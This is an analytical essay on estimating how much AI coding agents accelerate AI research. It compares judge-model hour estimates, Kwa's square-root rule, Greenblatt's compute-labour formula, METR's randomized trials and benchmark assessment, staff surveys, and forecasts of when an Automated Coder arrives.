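Some Anthropic staff reported spending more time on certain tasks because they had to debug and clean up Claude's code. If a person would need an estimated ten hours to build an agent's feature and another four to fix its bugs later, the judge credits 14 hours for one working feature. Engineers who work by hand also create bugs, so only the repairs beyond those their code would have needed inflate the total. METR's judge ignores trivial bugs that the agent fixes in the same session, but a fix merged two weeks later looks like new work.

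*Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a model of checking to show how poor work can look efficient. Someone who over-trusts AI by a factor of m loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes overall, where κ is the average time needed to find an existing defect. Suppose κ is 20 minutes and m is 3, meaning the person behaves as if AI made a third as many errors as it does. They save about 22 minutes of checking but later lose the equivalent of 40 minutes to the extra defects they miss, for a net loss of 18. The time savings factor rises at first because the person spent less time, and it may rise again when the judge credits the repair. The minutes are illustrative because the formula depends on a simple model in which a careful worker does exactly the right amount of checking.

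### Comparing the remedies

#### A fixed basket of tasks

The most direct way to remove composition change is to keep the tasks the same. A company could select 100 tasks that were typical before AI, have its engineers do a comparable set each year with the latest tools, and record how long the tasks take. It would weight each kind of task by how much time people spent on it before AI. This measures the old-task factor, which is a lower bound on the gain if people choose their work well.

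METR's recent pilot used only one task, so nobody could raise the measured speedup by switching to easier work. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. METR found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8. But one task with a clear numerical score can't represent a research job, and AI may be unusually good at such tasks.

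A fixed basket also goes out of date. In the worked week, when the next model cuts the effort of building tools by another factor of four, the old-task factor rises only from 1.90 to 1.98, while the true gain rises from 2.4 to 3.4. Statistical agencies deal with this by updating the basket regularly and multiplying the changes from one period to the next. If the AI gains in the worked week had arrived in two equal proportional steps, with the engineer adjusting after each, this method would narrow the bounds from 1.9–3.6 to about 2.1–2.9.

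To apply it, a company would need to know how long this year's tasks would take with last year's AI. Nobody appears to have tested whether judge models can estimate those times. Experiments such as METR's pilot can measure them directly while the older models remain available.

#### Reweighting by task type

Researchers could instead sort existing pull requests into types, calculate a factor for each type, and weight the factors by how people divided their time before AI. This is much easier than running an experiment, but the result depends heavily on how the factors are averaged. In the worked week, the weights are 75% and 25% and the factors are 1.5 and 10. A simple weighted average of the factors gives 3.6, which removes none of the overstatement. Averaging the share of its old time that each type of task still takes, then inverting the result, gives the old-task factor of 1.9. Averaging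 the logarithms of the factors and converting back gives 2.4, which is right only if the elasticity of substitution is 1.

Reweighting also fails if people switch tasks within a type. Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude conversations found that tasks took 80% less time, a fivefold speedup, in occupational categories that covered about 11% of work, weighted by wages. A standard approximation, 0.11 × ln 5, gives a productivity gain of roughly 17%. METR objects that the conversations may not be typical of their categories. Translating a paragraph into French may go five times faster with Claude, but that doesn't mean every job in the translation category does.

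Suppose someone spends nine hours a week on difficult reports and one on routine summaries. AI makes writing the summaries five times faster and doesn't help with the reports. The person still spends one hour on summaries but now writes five times as many. Anyone who looked only at the AI-assisted work would find a factor of 5 and apply it to all ten hours. With AI, the original work would take 9.2 hours instead of 10, a gain of about 9%. Narrower categories would help, but judges would then have to sort tasks accurately into many small groups, some of which barely existed before AI.

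#### Asking what people would have done anyway

Only people who know the project can say what work they would have done on it without AI. The question they answer needs a time frame, because "would you have done this?" could mean this week or ever. It should also measure how much they value the work. For example, when merging a pull request, an engineer could state the most time they would have spent making the result by hand. If the judge estimates 12 hours and the engineer would have spent no more than three, the company would count three.

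METR has asked a similar question about a whole month's work: how long would people have needed without AI to deliver something equally valuable? It recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the engineers. But managers know less about individual changes, and many engineers haven't worked without AI recently. A company could test the answers by temporarily removing AI access for randomly selected optional tasks and seeing which ones people still do.

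#### Following whether code survives

A company can also check whether engineers delete or rewrite a change within weeks. If they do, the change may have been worth less than its estimated hours suggest. The check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it catches some repairs and reverted changes that a judge misses when it reads pull requests one at a time.

How long code survives is a poor measure of its value on its own. A dashboard that nobody opens can stay in a repository for years, while a script that settles an important research question may be useful for only one afternoon. Teams that move quickly also replace good code sooner. Comparing AI-assisted code with older code of the same type from the same team would account for some of these differences. Records of how often people run each tool would help identify code that survives only because nobody has removed it. Codex's public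 history is enough to calculate survival for Codex, but only OpenAI could find out whether its staff use the internal tools they build.

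## From estimated hours to the pace of AI research

Even with a credible figure for how much more code its staff produce than they did before AI, a company still has to work out what that means for research, because researchers also do work other than coding and research depends on inputs other than labor. Most public reasoning about this step starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of merged code per contributor, but the same arithmetic works for a rise measured in estimated unassisted hours.

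### Kwa's square-root rule

In July 2026, Kwa modelled a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises M-fold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, research output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

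Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. An eightfold rise gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they spent 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by checking how its researchers spent their time before they had coding agents.

M is the factor by which total code per person rises, not the speedup on each hour of coding. If AI makes coding four times as fast but people halve the time they spend on it, M is only 2. A time savings factor measures the speedup, so it can be used as M only if coding time has stayed the same. Kwa prefers total output because it also reflects how people reallocate their time, and people who choose their work well will spend more time on code only if more code is worth having.

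### Why substitution hardly matters at eightfold

Kwa also tried a more general formula than Cobb-Douglas, in which the share of time people spend on code can change depending on how easily code can substitute for other work. The result hardly depended on this elasticity of substitution, which nobody knows for AI research.

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move their time elsewhere. An eightfold rise in code output would then require a much larger speedup in coding, about 23-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Researchers would spend only 17% of their time coding and would gain mostly from the extra time for other work.

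If code is a good substitute for other research work, researchers move into coding because it has become the most productive thing they can do. With an elasticity of 2, they spend 83% of their time on it, so a 4.8-fold speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code. This modest speedup on most of the week is worth about as much as a very large one on a small part of it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup if M = 8 | Share of time spent coding if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 8 | Uplift if M = 4.4 | Uplift if M = 20 |
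|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The two effects balance almost exactly only when M is close to 7.4. For elasticities near 1, each increase of one unit changes the logarithm of uplift by about:

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. The answer is still fairly stable at M = 4.4, but at M = 20 it ranges from 3.4 to 6.0, so researchers will need to know the elasticity if code output keeps growing.

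Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to rule out very strong bottlenecks. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could only double their other work, even if coding became instant. They would then need only twice as much code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible.

This argument assumes that researchers write only as much code as their research needs. Someone confident that research has strong bottlenecks could reject that assumption and conclude that much of the new code contributes little. Data on how Anthropic's staff now divide their time would help settle this, because strong bottlenecks would imply that they now spend a much smaller share of it coding.

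### Where estimated hours would enter

M should hold code quality and wordiness constant, but a line count doesn't. Kwa's rough correction for wordier code reduces M from 8 to 4.4, which lowers uplift from 2.8 to 2.1. That correction is very uncertain, so a judge model could plausibly do better.

Anthropic could have a judge estimate how many hours a random sample of changes merged in 2021–2024, and another from the latest quarter, would have taken without AI. The ratio of estimated hours per contributor in the latest quarter to those in 2021–2024 would replace the line count as M. If the estimates were off by the same factor in both periods, the error would cancel. Outsiders can't do this with Codex because its history begins after coding agents arrived.

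The square root also makes the result less sensitive to the judge's errors. If the judge's estimates for recent code drifted up by a factor of 2, M would double but uplift would rise by only 41%. Uncertainty about β can therefore affect a company's uplift estimate as much as a fairly inaccurate judge can.

Better estimates of hours still wouldn't correct for a change in the mix of code. In another version of the model, Kwa divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that AI speeds up the low-stakes part far more. If low-stakes code becomes 27 times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes only three times as fast. He also assumes that the two are poor substitutes, since more dashboards can't replace a working training program.

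With an eightfold rise in total code, this version gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, depending on how much coding time used to go to low-stakes work. With a 4.4-fold rise, it gives 1.8 to 2.1. The model calculates the amount of each type of code as the time spent on it multiplied by the speedup, which is what a perfect judge would estimate. So even if a judge correctly found an eightfold rise in hours, the company would overestimate the uplift if it took the square root of the total rise. To avoid this, it would have to estimate the two types separately.

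### How confident Kwa and his colleagues are

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He thinks the true figure would be lower only if AI-written code were much wordier, if much of it were barely useful, or if researchers were writing code for reasons other than research progress. He finds each of these plausible, but thinks the effects are unlikely to be large enough to lower the figure that far.

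He also gives reasons uplift could be higher. In the model, AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. The eightfold figure also covers only about the first half of a quarter in which output was still growing, so output may have been more than ten times the old level by the end of June.

Other METR staff disagree with the modelling assumptions or the conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI makes code 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's staff are producing only about 2.5 times as much real code. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also more worried than Kwa about which people the company's average covers.

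Removing barely useful code, as Rush wants to do, risks discounting some of it twice. In Kwa's basic model, code already becomes less valuable as people produce more of it, and after an eightfold rise an additional unit is worth about 35% of what it was before (2.83 / 8). Removing more is justified if people write code that takes more time to write than it is worth, or if the value of additional code falls faster than it does in the model. Nobody has published the data needed to tell how much of Anthropic's code fits either description.

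### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need computing power, or compute. Ryan Greenblatt's rule for combining the two appears in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026:

pace of research = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If everyone worked twice as fast and had twice as much compute for experiments, research would go twice as fast. If compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of 2.1 makes it about 1.5 times as fast.

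Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. The post also adds a step that Kwa's calculation omits. AI models improve partly because companies train them with more compute, and faster research doesn't speed up that part. Greenblatt attributes about a third of progress to it and the rest to better algorithms, so:

overall progress = 2/3 × pace of research + 1/3

The next table applies both steps to Kwa's figures and Rush's.

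| Rise in code output | Uplift | Pace of research (exponent 0.3) | Pace of research (0.55) | Pace of research (0.7) | Overall progress (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The last column comes closest to measuring research acceleration. It varies much less than the first, so large disagreements about code output lead to fairly small disagreements about progress. With an eightfold rise, the choice of exponent changes the estimated pace of research about as much as correcting for wordiness and low-value code.

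The additional step matters most for thresholds. Kwa calculates that research would go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5, while Greenblatt calculates that overall progress would go twice as fast only at about 5.3. Under the square-root rule, these uplifts would require 12 and 28 times as much code. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the more relevant figure if Greenblatt's constants are right.

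Anthropic seemed to have a much higher figure in mind in April. Its staff had reported a productivity gain of about 4x in a survey, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's post is very sceptical that this could mean an uplift of 40x, and says the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. Greenblatt's low-confidence guess at the time was that actual uplift was about 1.55x.

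These disagreements partly reflect different meanings of "productivity". Greenblatt distinguishes two that estimated hours can't tell apart:

- Serial acceleration is as useful as having every employee work several times as fast.
- Parallel acceleration is as useful as having several times as many employees with the same mix of skills.

The formula requires serial acceleration, which is much more valuable than parallel acceleration by the same multiple. Suppose an engineer used to finish one project every three weeks. With AI, the engineer could finish one project a week, or run three at once and finish them all after three weeks. A judge would estimate the same total hours in both cases, but in the first case the engineer can use the results of each project to plan the next. Someone who supervises many agents at once may be closer to the second case, so putting that person's estimated hours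 into the formula could exaggerate the effect on research.

Growth in compute makes it hard to tell how much of an acceleration is due to AI. Kwa notes that compute is roughly tripling every year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast (3^0.45). That growth would mostly have happened without AI's help, so research acceleration should exclude it. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. Tadepalli estimates that if Anthropic has expanded its research compute in proportion to uplift, AI accounts for less than half of the company's recent acceleration.

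If uplift and compute both double, Greenblatt's rule implies that research goes twice as fast. Doubling uplift alone would make it 1.46 times as fast. Whether AI caused the rest of the speedup depends on whether the company would have bought the extra compute anyway, which a judge model can't determine by reading code changes.

### More code but little more finished work at 718 firms

The best evidence on how much extra code turns into finished work comes from ordinary software companies. Chen and Stratton used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The records cover the work of about 700,000 workers, from first commit to deployment, between January 2021 and March 2026.

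Firms began using AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted a tool with those that had not yet, or never did. For example, if code output rose by 35% at adopters and 5% at the others over the same period, they would attribute the difference to the tool. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect all firms alike.

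The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials took, which probably had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. The assumption would fail if firms tended to adopt agents just as they started ambitious new projects.

Coding agents increased lines of code added by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types, had smaller effects, of which only a 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

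Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has reached users, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to longer reviews, so code was probably waiting for people to check it.

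Chen and Stratton tested whether the number of issues had stayed flat because each one became larger. They trained a statistical model to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue, which is similar to the effort estimates that judge models make. The average predicted length didn't change. They also found no significant effect on employment that would suggest firms had kept output steady with fewer people, although their results don't rule out a fall in engineering staff of up to 13.8%.

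The results don't rule out Kwa's rule. If coding took half of engineers' time, the rule would predict about 14% more finished work from 30% more lines of code, and about 11% more from 23% more pull requests. The study's upper limit of 12% lies between these predictions. Its central estimates are lower than both, so the rule may be too generous.

Kwa describes his assumption that AI gives no help outside coding as pessimistic, but the review delays challenge it. If AI-written code takes longer to review, AI can slow down the rest of the job. A 10% fall in what people get done outside coding would reduce Kwa's uplift only slightly, from 2.8 to about 2.7, but the effect could grow if people have to review eight times as much code.

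These percentages probably don't carry over to AI companies. The 30% is an average for firms that adopted agents, including employees who rarely used them, and most of the data predate the latest models. Anthropic's eightfold rise is far larger, but it only compares two periods, with no control group. Researchers also write a lot of code that they run once for an experiment, and this code needs less review than code that customers depend on. An AI company can also reorganise its reviews around its own tools.

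AI companies are unlikely to escape bottlenecks altogether. If engineers can write experiments faster than the company can run them, the bottleneck will be compute instead of code review. In its April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the acceleration it saw was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment", which suggests that deciding what to try could be another limit.

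### Whether hours track research value

These calculations all assume that the amount of work is a reasonable guide to how much research a team gets done. That assumption could be badly wrong if most progress comes from a few unusual ideas. Some evidence on this comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors.

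Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, a researcher at METR used Claude Code to classify every record by how deep its main idea was:

- Shallow records involved simple changes, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting one setting.
- Moderate records adapted a known technique in a way that took expertise.
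- Deep records contained a new idea or an unexpected use of an old one.
- A breakthrough was a new research contribution that others widely adopted.

Shallow and moderate records together produced a roughly 21-fold speedup, which leaves about 1.5-fold for all the deeper ideas (31 / 21). One contributor gained 30% essentially by switching to a newly released library. This split between shallower and deeper records is encouraging for using hours as a guide to research progress, because it suggests that a large amount of competent engineering can matter more than occasional brilliant ideas.

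The classification measures how obvious an idea was, though, and nobody recorded how long the contributors worked. A shallow change may have taken an afternoon, or it may have been the one success among fifty settings somebody tried. The records contain only successes, so a judge would miss the work spent on failed attempts.

Value is just as hard to judge from the code. The third record introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted. Muon's effect on the speedrun was only a small part of its value, and a judge estimating how long it took to write would miss most of that value. New ideas may also be becoming more common. Only one of the first 20 records used an idea invented for the speedrun, compared with a third of the later ones.

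AI agents shared credit with people for four of the records, none of them deep. That isn't strong evidence that agents lack deep ideas, because recent human records looked similar and nobody disclosed how many attempts the agents had made. For one of these records, an agent discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. Correcting a fault like that may take very little code, so the estimated hours for the fix would probably be a poor measure of how useful the discovery was.

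The speedrun covers only one part of AI research, at a tiny scale, and large models may improve for different reasons. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most progress in AI software might come from better training data, and much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. Preparing better data takes a lot of ordinary engineering, which estimated hours could capture. Finding the few changes that work at large scale probably depends more on compute and judgement. If so, a rise in coding hours would speed up research less than Greenblatt's rule predicts.

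### What forecasts do with coding uplift

The AI Futures Project uses coding uplift to predict when a company will have an Automated Coder. It defines this as AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version of the forecast, which Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. The waiting time is then:

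months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at Automated Coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that coding uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

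If uplift were 3 instead of 2, uplift minus one would be twice as large, and the date would come one doubling time earlier, in December 2027. If uplift were 1.5, the date would be October 2028. A factor-of-2 error in uplift minus one therefore moves the forecast by only 5 months.

Because the forecast uses uplift minus one, the same proportional error in a judge model's estimates matters more when uplift is low. Suppose someone uses a time savings factor of 3 as coding uplift when the true uplift is 1.5. Uplift minus one is then 2 instead of 0.5, so the forecast is two doublings, or 10 months, too early. If the factor is 12 and the true uplift is 6, the factor is still twice the true uplift, but the forecast is only about 6 months too early.

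The doubling time matters at least as much. With the other inputs unchanged, a doubling time of 3.5 months gives a forecast of November 2027, and one of 7 months gives February 2029. Kokotajlo based his estimate partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings. The forecasters adjusted for Mythos Preview being unusually capable and got a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5 months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

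The two surveys aren't directly comparable. According to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's post, the first figure was a median among people selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second was a geometric mean. METR (2026) also found that an earlier survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

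The forecasters argue that employees' exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time unless it had grown. This is true if people exaggerate uplift minus one by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate uplift itself. For example, if both survey answers were 20% too high, true uplift would have risen from 1.04 to 3.3, and uplift minus one would have doubled almost six times instead of 3.6. A judge whose estimates were too high by a constant factor would create the same problem. Current uplift would look too high, which brings the forecast forward, and uplift minus one would seem to grow too slowly, which pushes the forecast back.

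Regular effort estimates from one fixed judge could still improve on these surveys, particularly if the company calibrated them against recorded time. But they would have a limited effect on the final forecasts, because the full model also uses revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and each forecaster chooses how much weight to give each method. In August, the forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, so a five-month shift from a better uplift estimate would have resolved little of their disagreement.

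By November, Lifland and colleagues were relying mainly on METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With Greenblatt's constants, that productivity gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2, and employees would have to be about 3.7 times as productive to speed it up by a factor of 1.7.

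## How the estimates compare with experiments, surveys and model progress

Besides estimated hours, evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research includes METR's timings of developers working with and without AI, companies' surveys of their staff, and METR's measurements of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. The results range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold speedup. Much of the disagreement is because these sources measure different quantities, in different groups of people, with AI tools from up to 20 months apart.

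### METR's randomized trials

METR's trial in early 2025 covered 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when METR allowed AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is a time savings factor of 1 / 1.19, or 0.84. The developers nevertheless believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR's trial used random assignment, so it had the control group that code histories lack and could measure directly what a judge model can only estimate. A judge might well have missed the slowdown that the trial found. Developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines with AI, and a judge whose estimates rose with the square root of length would have overestimated the hours for that code by a factor of about 1.35. Because tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, the judge's estimates would have implied a small speedup, by a factor of 1.35 / 1.19, or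 about 1.13.

The trial tested AI tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In the second round, begun in August 2025, METR (2026) found that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include zero effect.

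The change between rounds is somewhat clearer than the second result alone. Dividing the first result (1.19) by the returning developers' second result (0.82) gives about 1.45. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for that ratio would be about 1.05 to 2.0, so AI probably became more useful to this group within a year. The comparison is rough because the first result also includes six developers who didn't return.

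METR called the new data unreliable, mainly because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were missing. One recruit told METR they avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has one such issue and nine tasks that take 4 hours each with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a speedup of about 1.5 times. If the developer leaves out the 20-hour issue, the trial will show no speedup.

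Some developers also said the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Unlike a measure of completion time, a judge model that reads the code could in principle account for these differences.

### When one person runs several agents

Both rounds assigned AI to one task at a time. This works if people finish one task before starting the next, but people who use several agents work on many tasks at once.

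Suppose two tasks would each take 4 hours by hand. With agents, each takes 3 hours from start to finish, but the developer overlaps them and finishes both in 3.5 hours. If the developer records 3 hours for each task, the reported saving will be 25%. The real saving is 56%, because 8 hours of work took 3.5. The rules of the trial also reduce the overlap, since the developer can't use agents on about half of the submitted tasks.

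Estimated hours have the advantage that researchers don't have to decide which minutes of a person's day went to which task. A judge estimates how long each piece of work would have taken, and researchers can divide the total by the length of the whole day.

An experiment could avoid the problem by assigning people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. METR is considering this design but expects even more developers to refuse. The results would also be less precise with the same number of people.

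METR's recent pilot measured a 1.8-fold speedup from a newer model over an older one. Calculating the speedup over working without AI would also require knowing how much the older model helped on the same task, which nobody has measured. If the older model made people 1.5 times as fast, for example, the combined speedup would be about 2.7-fold.

### What staff report

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees were saying the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, up from a reported gain of about 4x in the spring. The 12x figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

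People can interpret these questions in different ways. Suppose coding used to take half of someone's week and AI now makes it 12 times as fast, without helping with anything else. What used to take a week would now take 0.5 + 0.5 / 12, or about 0.54, weeks, so the overall speedup is about 1.8. The person could truthfully answer either 12 or 1.8, depending on whether "work" means coding or the whole job.

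Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, took the 4x figure to mean serial acceleration, which would have to cover even meetings and thinking. He considered a gain of that size very unlikely in April. Most people answering a quick survey probably did not have such a demanding comparison in mind.

Self-reports can also be wrong when the question is clear. Developers in METR's first trial thought they had saved time on tasks that had taken longer, overestimating their speedup by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 × 1.19). If Anthropic's staff overestimated 12x by the same factor, the true figure would still be about 8x. But we can't infer much from the trial about the size of the error now, since people may misjudge a day spent supervising ten agents much more than a task they did themselves. Wording matters too, since technical workers in METR's survey gave considerably lower answers about value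 than about speed.

Surveys can also understate what AI does, which matters when a company uses one to argue that a model is safe. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued, partly from a survey of staff who used the model, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR gave the survey little weight because of its small sample and framing, and found its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative, which made automation look slightly less likely than the responses showed.

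METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options. Some of the survey material METR saw for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* isn't public, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

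### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of the sources so far measure how fast people work, but in its November assessment METR examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They reviewed internal data, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment.

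The main public evidence on model progress is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before it included the newest unreleased models.

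The interval is too narrow. Brinsa explains that it allows for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of models or for assumptions about how hard the tasks are. Changing those assumptions gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

The assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. Suppose a company's best models score 100, 110 and 129 in successive years. The score rises by 10 points and then by 19, so progress seems 1.9 times as fast the second time. But if the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, those 19 points might represent only as much improvement as 12 points lower on the index, and progress would be 1.2 times as fast.

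When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.4 is a poor estimate of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before October 2025, which makes any later improvement look larger.

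METR also relied on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have judged it for themselves.

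METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the old rate, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the estimate for all developers gives only about 1.3 times.

The 80% figure is much less certain than the benchmark trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

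Benchmark progress can also accelerate without much help from AI. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability around the release of reasoning models in 2024, when AI was doing far less of the research. A new training method was the likely cause. Epoch AI cautions that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have improved as quickly, and METR's finding has the same limitation.

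### Anthropic's twofold threshold

METR's estimate of 1.9 is close to the doubling that Anthropic's policy calls dramatic acceleration, but it isn't quite the same quantity. METR's baseline is an average rate over about a year and a half. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, which may have been higher than METR's average. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy concerns capabilities overall.

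Anthropic's own estimate was also close to 2. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

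No public measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1. The policy doesn't require that precision, since the threshold is met if Anthropic expects a doubling that AI plausibly caused. This is one reason to take seriously Cotra's view that the company has already reached the threshold, even though the central benchmark estimate is slightly below it.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

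Estimated hours help predict progress only if the two are consistent. Cotra works backwards from METR's finding to see how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress.

Part of that progress comes from training compute, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra uses a wider range of 2 to 3. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally and compute follows its previous trend, labour uplift must be the square of the acceleration, or about 4 to 9 for Cotra's range.

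Cotra then raises this to about 10, because a faster pace is harder to sustain than to reach. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, while their number grows at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra says the estimate of 10 is very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12x that staff reported.

Squaring also magnifies errors, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. The next table applies the same reasoning to METR's benchmark estimates, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. It attributes a third of earlier progress to training compute, as Greenblatt does, and all of the acceleration to AI.

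| Benchmark estimate | Acceleration in overall progress | Acceleration in algorithms | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, lower limit | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.1 |
| Anthropic, central | 1.9 | 2.35 | 5.5 |
| Anthropic, upper limit | 2.8 | 3.7 | 13.7 |

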